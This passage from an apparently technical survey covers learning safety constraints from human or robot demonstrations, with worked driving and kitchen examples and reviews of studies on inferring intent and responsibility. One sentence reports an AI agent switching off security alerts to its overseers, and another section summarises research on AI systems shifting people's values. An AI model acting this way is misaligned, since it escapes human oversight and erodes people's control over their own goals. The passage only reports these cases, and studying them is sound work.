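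The effect of moving a limit to a different car depends on how the new car uses it. A simple system checks only the current state and brakes when the car reaches the edge of the forbidden region. A planner uses a model of its own car to predict where each action would lead, and rejects any plan that would later enter the region. The results at 20 m/s are as follows.

| Limit learned from | Car that uses it | Check of the current state | Planner that looks ahead |
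|---|---|---|---|
| Strong car | Weak car | Brakes at 25 m and hits the wall | Brakes at 50 m and stops |
| Weak car | Strong car | Brakes at 50 m, twice the distance it needs | Stays out of the same region |

In the first row, the check lets the weak car continue at full speed until it is 25 m from the wall, and the car then hits the wall at 14 m/s. The planner avoids this because it accounts for the fact that the weak car can't stop in 25 m. An agent that learns by trial and error in a simulator of the weak car should learn this too, since every run in which it brakes too late ends in the forbidden region.

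Looking ahead doesn't help in the second row, because the limit itself is too cautious. At 30 m from the wall, the strong car could safely drive at almost 22 m/s, but the limit allows only about 15. If the wall comes into view when the car is 30 m away and driving at 20 m/s, no plan satisfies the limit, although braking hard would stop the car in time. Qadri and colleagues note that a borrowed limit can be impossible for any policy to satisfy.

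They analysed such cases in theory, without training agents to test them, and one of their conclusions looks wrong. They agree that a less agile system isn't restricted unnecessarily by the limit of one so agile that its tube is no larger than the failure set. But they expect the limit of a moderately agile system to make the less agile one avoid states in which it could have stayed safe. The two cars are a counterexample. When the weak car brakes from just over 50 m away from the wall, it has slowed to 14 m/s by the time it is 25 m away. The strong car could stop from that speed in 12.5 m, so its limit permits the weak car's manoeuvre.

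The same argument works whenever two systems differ only in the strength of their controls, as in Qadri and colleagues. Any manoeuvre that keeps the weaker system safe is also available to the stronger one, so no state along the way can lie in the stronger system's tube. If that tube is exact and the weaker system has a correct model of its own controls, using the tube as a constraint rules out none of the weaker system's safe manoeuvres.

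These results also qualify the case for learning a separate constraint instead of a penalty. Yue and colleagues favour constraints because they transfer better to new environments, but a constraint that works for every task in one car may be too loose or too strict in another. Anwar and colleagues did transfer a constraint between simulated robots with different bodies. Qadri and colleagues note that researchers commonly test these methods on agile systems, which can stop or turn almost at once. The tube is then hardly larger than the failure set, so the problem doesn't show up.

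### Separating the wall from the car

If an algorithm could recover the failure set, each machine could use it to compute its own tube. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) includes a method for computing the tube. It trains a neural network to approximate the largest set of states from which a robot can stay safe, and its design guarantees that the learned set never includes a failure state, however inaccurate the network is. But the method must be given the constraint, and it assumes that the robot's dynamics are the same in the training data and in use.

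To recover the failure set, Qadri and colleagues propose collecting demonstrations under several dynamics, learning a constraint from each, and keeping only the states that all of the constraints forbid. They leave this for future work. The wall would remain because it is in every car's tube, while states from which only some cars would crash would be removed.

With the two braking cars, the intersection is the strong car's tube, and the weak car's demonstrations add nothing. A third car with brakes of 40 m/s² would reduce the forbidden distance at 20 m/s from 25 m to 5 m. Adding more cars would never reduce it to zero, because a state leaves the intersection only if at least one car could escape from it, and no real car can stop from 20 m/s in a centimetre. The method gains more from machines with different strengths. If one car brakes well and another swerves well, the intersection contains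 only the states from which neither could escape.

Intersection tends to remove false prohibitions, because a safe state missing from one set of demonstrations may appear in another. But it also permits a dangerous state if even one of the learned constraints wrongly permits it. Even a correct intersection is too loose for a car that checks only its current state, since it would allow the weak car to travel at 20 m/s when it is 30 m from the wall.

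For rewards, changing the dynamics works better. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different dynamics can resolve the ambiguity about the reward. Their algorithm first goes through all the available dynamics in turn, then requests demonstrations under those that should reveal most about what is still uncertain. It learned equally transferable rewards with up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods. The theory assumes a demonstrator who is optimal apart from a known degree of randomness. Villin and colleagues recommend the approach when changing the surroundings costs little compared with recording a skilled operator, as when a laboratory can alter the weight or friction of the objects that a robot handles. Finding drivers for a range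 of cars with very different brakes would cost more.

Qadri and colleagues suggest another option, which is to restrict the constraint to features that don't depend on the dynamics. For example, a constraint that depends only on distance can't express a stopping distance, which varies with speed. Since people park close to walls, the demonstrations would include almost every distance at some speed, and the algorithm would forbid only the wall itself. The designer then has to know in advance that the rule concerns distance and not speed, and a planner has to work out when to brake.

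Algorithms can also account for the dynamics explicitly, as Zhang and colleagues do by including the laws of motion as a separate term in their optimality conditions. If the designer specifies that the constraint is a boundary on position, the solver can attribute the early braking to the car's dynamics and only the final stopping point to the wall. Errors in the assumed dynamics can then distort the inferred constraint, and Zhang and colleagues analyse how sensitive it is to these errors.

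Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Safety Filtering*, recover the obstacle itself by using much more information about the demonstrator, which is another robot. In their main example, two robots carry a piece of furniture, and only one of them knows about an obstacle. That robot has a *safety filter*, a program that changes its intended action as little as possible to keep it safe. Let $h$ be the squared distance to the obstacle's centre minus the square of a safety radius $r$. The filter requires that

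$$h(s_{t+1})\ge(1-\gamma)\,h(s_t),$$

where $\gamma$ is now a number between 0 and 1 that controls how quickly the robot may approach.

The other robot compares the intended action with the corrected one. In the simplest case, the correction points directly away from the obstacle, which gives the obstacle's direction, and the filter's formula gives its distance. For example, suppose $r=1$ m, $\gamma=0.5$, and a robot intends to move forward 1 m but the filter allows only 0.76 m. The only obstacle ahead that fits these numbers has its centre 3 m from where the robot started. Nguyen and colleagues tested the method in simulations and on four-legged robots.

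The method can separate the obstacle from the robot's caution because the observer knows the robot's dynamics, its intended action, and the exact formula for its caution. A recording of a human driver shows when she brakes, but not what she would have done without the wall or how much margin she likes to leave.

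## What avoidance reveals about human intent

At half past five, a delivery driver with three parcels left passes a school at 38 mph, where the limit is 30. At that moment, she wants to finish her round by six. If asked later, she might say that nobody should pass a school at that speed. Her employer, which plans to train automated vans on recordings of her driving, wants parcels to arrive on time and no fines. The parents on the street would like everyone to slow down to 20.

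All of these are intentions, in the sense of what a person wants to happen or to avoid, and they conflict. The recordings are good evidence of what the driver was trying to do at the time, weaker evidence of the standard she would endorse on reflection, and no evidence of what the parents want.

Definitions of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, also differ on whose intent counts. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) quotes several. One refers to the values and goals of the system's human operator, here the delivery company. Under another, a system is aligned if it does nothing that "we" would judge bad or dangerous, and "we" could include the parents.

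### From an empty shelf to a safety rule

Even if only one person's intent matters, it takes several steps to get from what she avoids to what she considers unsafe. Suppose a woman named Ruth keeps her cast-iron pots on the far counter, although the shelf above the stove is closer. A robot that learns from recordings of her kitchen could infer a safety rule against putting heavy pots on the shelf. That inference needs five premises:

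1. Apart from any danger, the shelf would have suited Ruth better than the counter.
2. She knew that she could put the pots there.
3. She was able to lift them that high.
4. She decided against it because a pot might fall on someone.
5. Her view of what is too dangerous is the one the robot should follow.

If each premise has a 90% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are, the argument has only a 59% chance of being sound. If a premise is false, the shelf may still be dangerous, but Ruth's behaviour is no longer a reason to think so.

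Inverse constraint learning uses the known reward to conclude that the shelf was better, so that conclusion can be wrong in the same way as it was for the waiter who liked the view. The other premises can be false even when the reward is right.

People often don't know about the better option. Rauch, Larcom and Willems (2015) estimate in *The benefits of forced experimentation* that a significant fraction of London Underground passengers do not take their best route, even though commuters make the same trip hundreds of times a year. When a strike forced many passengers to try other routes, some found better ones and kept using them. The effect was stronger in areas where the Underground map is more distorted, which suggests that passengers had been missing information. An algorithm that observed these passengers before the strike, with travel time as the known reward, would have marked the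 faster routes as off limits.

Habit can have the same effect even on someone who knows about the alternative. Rauch and colleagues doubt that the effort of searching explains the passengers' behaviour, and conclude that people experiment too little in normal times. Ruth may have put her pots on the counter the day she moved in and never thought about it again. In that case she never considered using the shelf, so she didn't reject it as dangerous.

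Sometimes people do reject an option deliberately, but for a reason other than danger. A driver in a traffic jam can see that the bus lane is empty, but she stays out because the city reserves it for buses. An automated car should normally stay out too, but the reason for the rule matters most when the car needs to make an exception. If it has learned that the lane is dangerous, it may brake too late behind a fallen cyclist when it could have steered into the lane.

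A driver can also avoid something purely because it is dangerous and still be a poor example of safe driving. Someone who overtakes on blind bends and holds back only in fog takes more risk than most passengers would accept.

Even ordinary drivers may not want a car that drives the way they do. For *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (2018), Basu, Yang and colleagues recorded 15 students in a driving simulator. In a later session, the students rode in simulated autonomous cars with four driving styles: their own, another student's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. The researchers had smoothed the recordings and changed the scenery so that the students would not recognise their own driving.

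Nine of the 15 participants preferred a driving style other than their own on at least one task, and overall they preferred significantly more defensive driving. On each task, at least 80% chose the style they thought was closest to their own, but between 46% and 67% were wrong about which style that was. The style they preferred correlated at 0.86 with the style they believed was theirs, but the believed style correlated at only 0.40 with their actual style.

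Adding a fixed safety margin to what people do would not solve this problem. On a task with a slowing car ahead, the students on average chose a less defensive style than their own, partly because several had driven more cautiously than any of the other cars they could choose. The study was also small, and most participants were under 25. But it shows that how a person drives, how she thinks she drives and how she wants to be driven can all differ.

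### When someone can't and when someone mustn't

The remaining premise is that Ruth could lift the pots onto the shelf. If she has a bad shoulder, she will leave the shelf empty whether or not it is dangerous. More recordings can't show whether the reason is her shoulder or a safety rule, just as they couldn't show why the walker in the park kept off the grass.

In *Watch, Infer, Coordinate*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) studied incapacity of this kind in simulated robots. Two robots carry an object together, and one has a hidden physical limit, such as a joint that can't turn past a certain angle. A third robot, the helper, watches them, then replaces the unimpaired robot on a new task where obstacles block the direct path. If the impaired robot never turned its joint very far, it may have been unable to, or the task may not have required it.

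The helper knows the goal of each demonstration and has a model of how robots choose their actions. For every candidate limit $c$, it calculates how probable that limit makes the behaviour of both robots. Leaving aside some details, its belief in each candidate is

$$b(c\mid\mathcal{D})\;\propto\;p(c)\prod_{t}\rho_c\big(a_t^{D},a_t^{P}\mid s_t\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations, $p(c)$ is the probability of the limit before seeing the demonstrations, $a_t^P$ is the impaired robot's action at step $t$, and $a_t^D$ is its partner's. The partner's actions carry information about the limit because the partner has to compensate for what the impaired robot can't do. With two robot arms on fixed bases and one demonstration, using both robots' actions reduced the error in the inferred limit from 0.068 to 0.031, where 0 is a perfect match.

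The inferred limits were also useful on the new tasks, as these success rates show.

| Setting | No knowledge of the limit | Inferred limit | True limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rod in two dimensions | 52% | 93% | 96% |
| Arms on fixed bases | 0% | 85% | 89% |
| Arms on mobile bases | 26% | 63% | 70% |

The conditions favoured the algorithm because the researchers generated the demonstrations from the same model of behaviour that it assumes. The algorithm also considered only physical limits as candidates. If a robot could turn its joint but its owner had forbidden it to, the robot would move as if the joint could not turn and its partner would compensate accordingly, so the algorithm would classify the prohibition as an incapacity. Inverse constraint learning makes the opposite mistake and would classify Ruth's bad shoulder as a prohibition.

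Ye and colleagues don't need to distinguish a safety rule from a physical limit, because the helper has to work around either one. The difference matters for a robot that replaces Ruth, which should keep her safety rules but has no reason to copy the limits of her bad shoulder. As with the simulated robots, other people's behaviour may help tell them apart. If Ruth's son puts the pots on the shelf for her whenever he visits, the shelf probably isn't off limits.

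### Treating whatever people do as safe

These errors all produce rules that nobody intended. An algorithm can also make the opposite mistake and accept something dangerous because people do it. Lindner and colleagues' method counts everything the demonstrators did as safe, and Scobee and Sastry's can't forbid anything that appears in even one recording.

Real drivers often don't meet that assumption. According to the Department for Transport's *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain*, 43% of car drivers exceeded the limit on 30 mph roads in free-flowing traffic in 2024, as did 44% on motorways. If an algorithm learned from ten randomly chosen drivers on one of these 30 mph roads, there would be a 99.6% chance that at least one of them was speeding. If it assumed that every driver obeyed the limit, it would then have to infer a limit at least as high as the fastest driver's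 speed.

Discarding a fixed share of the fastest drivers wouldn't work either, because the proportion who speed varies so much. Business Motoring's *Speeding down since 2018, finds DfT* reports that 9% of drivers sped on single carriageways with the national speed limit, compared with 70% on 30 mph roads at five in the morning. It also quotes a director of IAM RoadSmart, a road safety charity, who attributes more than 300 deaths in 2023 to excessive speed.

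Some of these drivers may not have been doing anything dangerous, since a car at 31 mph also counts as over the limit, and some limits may be lower than safety requires. The recorded speeds don't show which limits are too low. Deciding that requires evidence about crashes and a judgement about how many are acceptable.

Software agents can make a similar mistake by treating silence in their instructions as consent. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that an agent had switched off automatic alerts to the company's security team because of an earlier instruction not to send messages during a search.

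### What people want and how they err

There are at least two explanations for the delivery driver's 38 mph. She may accept the risk, or she may dislike it but misjudge her speed when she is in a hurry. A van that follows her intent would drive at 38 mph in the first case and more slowly in the second. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone isn't enough to distinguish what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it.

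We can describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what she wants, and a *planner* $p$, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all her biases and mistakes. If $\pi$ is the behaviour we observe, then $p(R)=\pi$. But for any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output $\pi$. For example, if a cook always turns her pan handles away from the edge of the stove, her behaviour is consistent with any reward function.

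| How she plans | What she wants |
|---|---|
| Does what best serves her wants | No spills |
| Does what worst serves her wants | Spills |
| Turns the handles inward regardless of her wants | Anything |

More recordings would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Changing the surroundings doesn't solve the problem either. In the park, a longer detour could help distinguish a prohibition from a dislike of wet shoes, but only if we assume the walker acts sensibly on whichever reason she has.

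A robot that has only a person's behaviour to learn from could serve her very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem which implies that, whatever the robot does, there is some reward function for which it does at least half as badly as possible. Since every reward function fits the person's behaviour, watching her can't rule that one out.

The natural reply is that a cook who wants spills and always fails to cause them is absurd, and that we should prefer simpler explanations. This preference is known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann make it precise with Kolmogorov complexity, written $K$, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Let $(p,R)$ be the true explanation of the cook's behaviour, and let $(p_\pi,0)$ be an empty one, in which she wants nothing and her planner always outputs $\pi$. Then

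$$K(p_\pi,0)\;\le\;K(\pi)+c_1\;\le\;K(p,R)+c_1+c_2,$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants. The second inequality holds because a program that contains the true planner and reward needs only a few more lines to apply one to the other and output the behaviour. The first holds because a program that outputs the behaviour needs only a few more lines to turn it into a planner that ignores the reward. The empty explanation is therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.

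Describing the cook as someone who wants spills only adds two minus signs to the true description, one to the reward and one to the planner, so simplicity gives almost no reason to prefer either description.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true explanation is probably much longer than the empty one, because it has to specify every human bias in detail. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits affected how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They leave the claim about length as a conjecture, but if it is right, a preference for simplicity would favour the explanation in which the cook wants nothing.

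The result depends on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single symbol. It also seems to conflict with everyday life, where people often judge each other's wants and mistakes and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions* and argue that nobody can derive them from observation alone. An algorithm also needs such assumptions, so somebody has to choose them.

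### Assuming that people are rational

The most common assumption is that people usually pick better options over worse ones, as in Scobee and Sastry's model. This rules out the cook who wants spills. But the model treats errors as random, so it infers a preference from a consistent error. If the delivery driver misjudges her speed every evening, the algorithm will infer that she likes driving at 38.

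People can also be wrong about the facts. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences, count what an observer would have to determine. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, a complete description of someone's behaviour contains $|S|(|A|-1)$ independent numbers. Her preferences, her beliefs about what each action leads to and her discount factor contain

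$$1+|S|(|A|-1)+|S|^2|A|$$

numbers, even after the observer fixes one reward in each state. For 10 states and 3 actions, that means working out 321 unknowns from 20 numbers.

Economists often infer people's preferences by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. If Ruth leaves the shelf empty because she wrongly believes its bracket is loose, a researcher who makes this assumption will conclude that she dislikes the shelf. When the preferences are known, researchers can infer the beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players, who presumably want to win the game. With some further assumptions, where the players choose to serve reveals how they think each direction affects their chances. Few safety cases are this clear, because both the danger and how much people mind it are usually uncertain.

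Another standard assumption is that people discount the future at a constant rate. Psychological evidence suggests that they discount *hyperbolically*, which gives extra weight to whatever is immediate. Suppose someone scores how bad each outcome is, then divides the score by one plus the number of days until it occurs. Putting on gloves to handle drain cleaner is a nuisance that scores 3, and going without them causes a rash four days later that scores 10. Ten days in advance, the nuisance counts as 3/11, or 0.27, and the rash as 10/15, or 0.67, so she plans to wear the gloves. When it is time to use the drain cleaner, the nuisance counts as 3 and the rash as only 2, so she doesn't wear them.

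When people discount the future non-exponentially, their plans and actions can reflect different intentions, and a recording shows only the actions. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that inverse reinforcement learning generally can't recover enough about these people's preferences to identify the right policy.

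No simple model will describe people perfectly, so it matters how wrong a model can be before it does harm. For each of the standard models, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out exactly how a demonstrator's behaviour may differ from the model before the inferred reward becomes faulty. To use these conditions, a designer still has to know how the demonstrator really makes decisions.

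### Carefulness as a sign of danger

Another reply is to collect more than a record of which options people take. Ruth could explain why the shelf is empty, but people also give clues without being asked. Hanslope and Aitchison (2023) point out in *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* that people become much more careful when something terrible could happen. People avoid both catastrophes and merely unwelcome outcomes, and this extra care might distinguish the two.

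The idea was tested in a four-by-six grid with a cliff along one edge and a goal at the end of the cliff. The player chooses a direction and a level of carefulness $c$, then moves in the chosen direction with probability $1-2^{-c}$ and otherwise in a random direction. The player loses more points for each extra level of carefulness.

A simplified version shows why carefulness is informative. Suppose a player moves along the edge of the cliff, each level of carefulness costs one point, a quarter of all slips go over the edge, and falling costs $D$ points. Ignoring later moves, she wants to minimise

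$$c+\frac{D}{4}\,2^{-c}.$$

Level 3 is best if the penalty for falling, $D$, is between 32 and 64, and level 8 is best if it is between 1,024 and 2,048. Each extra level implies that the fall is about twice as bad. If we saw only that she never chose to step off the cliff, any large enough penalty would explain her behavior.

From 100 runs by a computed player, Hanslope and Aitchison's algorithm learned that the cliff was catastrophic. An existing method that leaves out carefulness located the cliff from 10,000 runs but greatly underestimated how bad falling was. The comparison is not entirely fair, because moves never went astray in the version of the task used for the existing method.

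The only human data came from one of the researchers, who played the game ten times. The estimates varied considerably but captured the severity of the fall. The player indicated greater care by holding down an arrow key for longer, and the screen showed the penalty for each level of care. People in a kitchen don't signal their level of care this way, so Hanslope and Aitchison suggest using the speed of their movements instead, but they have not tested this.

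Carefulness would be harder to interpret outside the game. People ice a cake slowly because they want it to look good, and a chef chops quickly with a very sharp knife because she has done it for years. Someone who doesn't know a pan is hot won't be careful with it. Carefulness is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies. The algorithm can infer danger from it only by assuming that people take more care when they have more to lose. That is a normative assumption, though a more plausible one than perfect rationality.

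### Following intent can reduce people's control

Mitelut and colleagues argue that even an algorithm that inferred intent correctly wouldn't make an AI system safe, because intentions are not fixed. They depend on upbringing, other people and circumstances, and increasingly on AI systems. A system that scores well when outcomes match what people want can improve its score by changing the outcomes or by changing what people want. Mitelut and colleagues expect advanced systems to do the latter, even if nobody designs them to seek power. People would then lose *agency*, meaning control over their present and future goals, while still feeling that they were getting what they wanted.

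In the paper's simulations, simple learning agents recommended actions to simulated people. Small random biases in the recommendations grew over time and narrowed the choices people made. When the agents could also influence people's values, they changed people's goals drastically, even when their influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. The paper proposes scoring a system's effect on people's agency separately from its other goals, and suggests a fixed limit on how much it may influence their values.

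Mitelut and colleagues argue that agency has to be a separate and primary goal, because it should not depend on what someone happens to want at the moment. They are replying to the objection that people want to stay in control of their lives, so a system that understood their intent correctly would already protect their agency. Their argument concerns systems far more capable than people, and they explicitly set aside problems such as how to build a safe self-driving car.

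A milder version of the problem could affect a household robot that learns from avoidance. Suppose a man stays off the stairs while his knee heals, and his robot infers that the stairs are off limits to him. It starts bringing everything he needs down to the ground floor. After his knee heals, he has little reason to go upstairs, so the robot continues to observe him avoiding the stairs.

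## What has been learned from recorded driving

Traffic data is the best available record of how ordinary people handle danger, because cars, cameras and drones can record drivers who are not giving a demonstration. Three studies each use this data to learn a different part of safety: what other drivers can be expected to do, how drivers share the work of avoiding a collision, and how much risk they take on average.

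### What another driver might do

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 25 m/s with another car beside it in the next lane. No position next to the other car is safe if its driver might swerve at any moment, but almost every position is safe if she is certain to keep to her lane.

Engineers often compute the backward reachable tube for a driver who will do anything her car can do to cause a crash. Leung, Veer and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations*, object that this assumption makes cars travelling side by side in neighbouring lanes count as unsafe. They instead learn from human driving which actions are reasonably foreseeable, then compute the tube for a driver who does the worst of those.

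To describe foreseeable actions, they use a *control barrier function*. This is a function $b$ of the situation that is positive outside an obstacle and zero at its edge. Safe behaviour has to satisfy

$$\dot b\ \ge\ -\alpha(b),$$

where $\dot b$ is the rate at which $b$ changes, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. A car may therefore approach quickly while it is far away, but must approach more slowly as it gets closer, and at the edge it may not approach at all. The robots that carried furniture together followed the same rule in discrete steps.

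A driver controls her acceleration, which changes the distance only by first changing her speed, so Leung and colleagues apply the rule twice. Let $b$ be the distance to a stationary obstacle straight ahead, $v$ the car's speed and $a$ its acceleration, and let both versions of $\alpha$ be simple multiples, $p_1$ and $p_2$. The two rules are then

$$v\le p_1 b\qquad\text{and}\qquad a\le p_1p_2\,b-(p_1+p_2)\,v .$$

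At 10 m/s and 30 m from the obstacle, a driver with $p_1=p_2=0.5$ has to brake by at least 2.5 m/s². With both at 1, she could still accelerate. The algorithm learns these two numbers, which measure how late a driver brakes. If a recorded driver coasts at that speed and distance, and the two numbers are equal, they must be at least 0.67, because any lower value would have required her to brake.

Because very high values would permit everything, the algorithm searches for low values that permit nearly everything the drivers did, allowing for some outliers. It gives little weight to cars that are far apart and assumes reasonable drivers never get into a situation where they can no longer avoid a collision.

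Leung and colleagues look only for the limits within which people avoid collisions. They contrast this with inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to recover a person's overall aims. Those aims include more than safety and differ between aggressive and passive drivers. Looking only for limits is a sensible way to avoid guessing at intent, but intent still influences the data. The limits have to permit nearly all the recorded behaviour, so a driver who brakes late because she is in a hurry loosens them for everyone.

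The training data came from a driving simulator. *Multimodal Probabilistic Model-Based Planning for Human-Robot Interaction* (2017) introduced the data, which consists of 1,105 trials driven by 19 pairs of people. Two cars started side by side and had to swap lanes within a short distance, as cars do where one joins a highway and another leaves it. An alarm sounded above 38 m/s to discourage people from driving as if in a video game. People may still have cut in more sharply than they would on a road, since nobody could get hurt.

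The researchers then classified a grid of possible situations, looking two seconds ahead. They classified 10.9% as unsafe under the worst-case assumption and 9.8% under the learned one. The reduction is modest but useful, because the narrower unsafe region no longer included cars that were simply driving in the next lane.

Leung and colleagues also scored recordings of real traffic on a Los Angeles highway. A score below zero means the other driver could force a collision under the given assumption. The recordings contained no collisions, so they expected every situation to count as safe. The lowest scores were as follows.

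| Assumption about the cars | Lowest score | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Other driver does her worst | −0.38 | 0.24 |
| Other driver does the worst that is foreseeable | −0.37 | 0.23 |
| Both keep their current velocity | −0.01 | 0.55 |
| Both brake fully without steering | 0.13 | 0.65 |

In the most dangerous situations, the learned assumption made almost no difference. Every situation was classified as safe only under the assumption that both cars brake fully. Leung and colleagues call this assumption the most optimistic and warn that it could make a car overconfident. They may be right, but these recordings can't show it, because a measure that classified every situation as safe would pass this test perfectly.

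### Who has to brake

When one car closes in on another, either driver can prevent the collision. A self-driving car will drive very cautiously if it assumes other drivers won't help, and may crash if it relies on them too much. In *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023) try to learn how people divide responsibility for avoiding collisions.

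They also use a control barrier function, here called $h$. To calculate it, they predict the smallest distance between two cars over the next second if both keep their speed and direction, and subtract a minimum of 0.4 m. Let $D$ be the rate at which $h$ would change if neither driver did anything, and $e_i$ the amount that driver $i$'s braking, accelerating or steering adds to that rate. With $N$ drivers, each has to satisfy

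$$e_i+\frac{1}{N}\big(D+\alpha(h)\big)\ \ge\ \gamma_i,\qquad\text{where}\quad \sum_i\gamma_i\ge 0 .$$

Here $\gamma_i$ is driver $i$'s responsibility. Zero means an equal share, a positive number a larger one, and a negative number a smaller one. These values can vary between situations. If they add up to at least zero and every driver meets her condition, adding the conditions together gives the ordinary barrier rule, so the cars stay safe.

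For example, suppose a car is 8.4 m behind another and is going 4 m/s faster. After a second, the gap would be 4.4 m, so $h=4$. At constant speeds, $h$ would fall at 4 m/s, but the study sets $\alpha(h)=0.5h$, so $h$ may fall at only 2 m/s. The drivers together have to slow the fall by the other 2 m/s. Each m/s² by which the rear driver brakes or the front driver accelerates slows it by 1 m/s.

- With equal shares, the rear driver brakes by 1 m/s² and the front driver accelerates by 1 m/s².
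- If the rear driver's responsibility is 1 and the front driver's is −1, the rear driver brakes by 2 m/s² and the front driver can carry on as before.

Most people would expect the second arrangement, and the algorithm learned something similar from recordings of traffic in Boston's Seaport district. It used a neural network that receives an image of the road layout and the cars' relative positions and speeds. The network assigned more responsibility to a driver with a car ahead of her than to one with a car behind. It also assigned a lot of responsibility to a driver waiting at an intersection while another car crossed.

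Cosner and colleagues recognise that a recording doesn't show whether a driver braked because she wanted to or because she had to. If the rear driver brakes at 3 m/s², her responsibility could be anything up to 2, and she might just like a large gap. Like Scobee and Sastry's method, their algorithm tends towards the strictest explanation, which here is the largest responsibility that fits the behaviour, although another term in the calculation keeps the estimates lower. The algorithm can therefore count a driver's preference for a gentle ride as part of her responsibility to others.

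To test the result, the researchers used a simulated driver that imitates people, made it reckless by adding 1 m/s² to its acceleration, and corrected its actions with one of three rules. They ran each rule in 120 ten-second scenarios.

| Rule | Safety violations | Time off the road | Distance score | Recorded human driving that breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the worst of others | 0.83% | 1.48% | 290 | 44.0% |
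| Equal shares | 2.50% | 0.59% | 309 | 8.1% |
| Learned shares | 0.83% | 0.54% | 308 | 9.5% |

The learned shares were as safe as the worst-case rule and allowed almost as much progress as equal shares. But if the safety percentages count scenarios, they correspond to one failure against three, which could easily be chance. Real drivers also broke the learned rule slightly more often than the equal one. That isn't strong evidence for the learned rule, but it doesn't prove that equal shares describe people better either, because a looser rule is easier to follow. People broke the worst-case rule 44% of the time, which is much clearer evidence against it.

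Cosner and colleagues also use the learned shares to assign blame in two collisions. In one, a car turns into a road in front of another car, which keeps accelerating and hits it. They call the turn irresponsible but consider the accelerating driver ultimately culpable, and they acknowledge that other interpretations are possible. A court would also consider who had right of way, but the algorithm was not given the traffic rules and learned only what drivers in that part of Boston usually do.

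### What drivers do on average

Both of these methods treat each moment separately. In *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) instead learn a cost whose total per trip, averaged over many trips, must stay under a limit. This suits human drivers, who sometimes get too close to the car in front, because a limit on the average allows for occasional lapses. In Scobee and Sastry's method, a single lapse would prove that the distance is permitted.

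Like Anwar and colleagues' algorithm, this one alternates between training an agent under the current cost function and adjusting that function. Each adjustment makes the agents trained so far as costly as possible, while the demonstrators stay within the limit $d$:

$$\max_c\ J_c(\pi_{\text{mix}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi_E)\le d .$$

Here $\pi_{\text{mix}}$ is a mixture of all the agents so far, with more weight on those that behave least like the demonstrators, and $\pi_E$ is the demonstrators' behaviour. An idealised version of this procedure provably ends with an agent that behaves like the demonstrators, but the practical version has no such guarantee.

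The researchers choose the limit $d$ before training, and it affects what the algorithm learns. In tests on small grids, a higher limit made the algorithm treat more places as costly, because the demonstrators could then visit costly places without exceeding it. On tasks where the demonstrators were programs and the true constraint was known, the algorithm learned more accurate costs than Anwar and colleagues' method did. For a simulated four-legged robot, for example, its mean squared error was 0.07, compared with 0.41 for their method.

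The highway test used about 100 recordings of real drivers, taken by drone in Germany. The agent controlled only its acceleration and had to reach the end of a straight road without a collision. The cost could depend only on the agent's speed and its distance from the car in front. In a later highway benchmark, by contrast, researchers invented the limits and trained programs to obey them.

The algorithm learned that a faster car needs a larger gap. At 20 m/s, it required roughly 60 to 80 m between the centres of the two cars, and at 40 m/s, 125 to 150 m. At both speeds, this is three to four seconds of travel. Two other methods, including one by Anwar and colleagues, required 160 to 180 m at 40 m/s and treated more of the drivers' behaviour as unsafe.

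The algorithm found a relationship between speed and distance that nobody had programmed, which is encouraging. But nobody knows the true constraint, so Gaurav and colleagues could check only whether the learned one looked sensible and agreed with the recordings. A long gap in the recordings may be there because the road was empty, not because the driver was keeping a safe distance. The cost function also ignores weather and traffic density, so it can't capture how the right merging distance changes with them.

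A second test shows more clearly how a habit can be mistaken for a safety rule. The researchers used about 1,000 recordings of German drivers changing lanes with no other vehicle around them, and let the cost depend on the car's sideways speed and its distance from the new lane. The algorithm learned that a car far from its target lane should not move away from it. With no other cars nearby, such movements are mostly pointless, since drivers who want to move left have no reason to steer right, whether or not it would be dangerous. Gaurav and colleagues nevertheless describe them as relatively unsafe or prohibited.

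In his doctoral thesis, *Techniques to learn constraints from demonstrations* (2025), Gaurav extends the method from average cost to chance constraints, which limit how often the cost of a trip, $C$, exceeds some level $\ell$. One approach is to tighten the average. If costs are never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}[C]\le \varepsilon\,\ell\quad\text{implies}\quad P(C>\ell)\le\varepsilon ,$$

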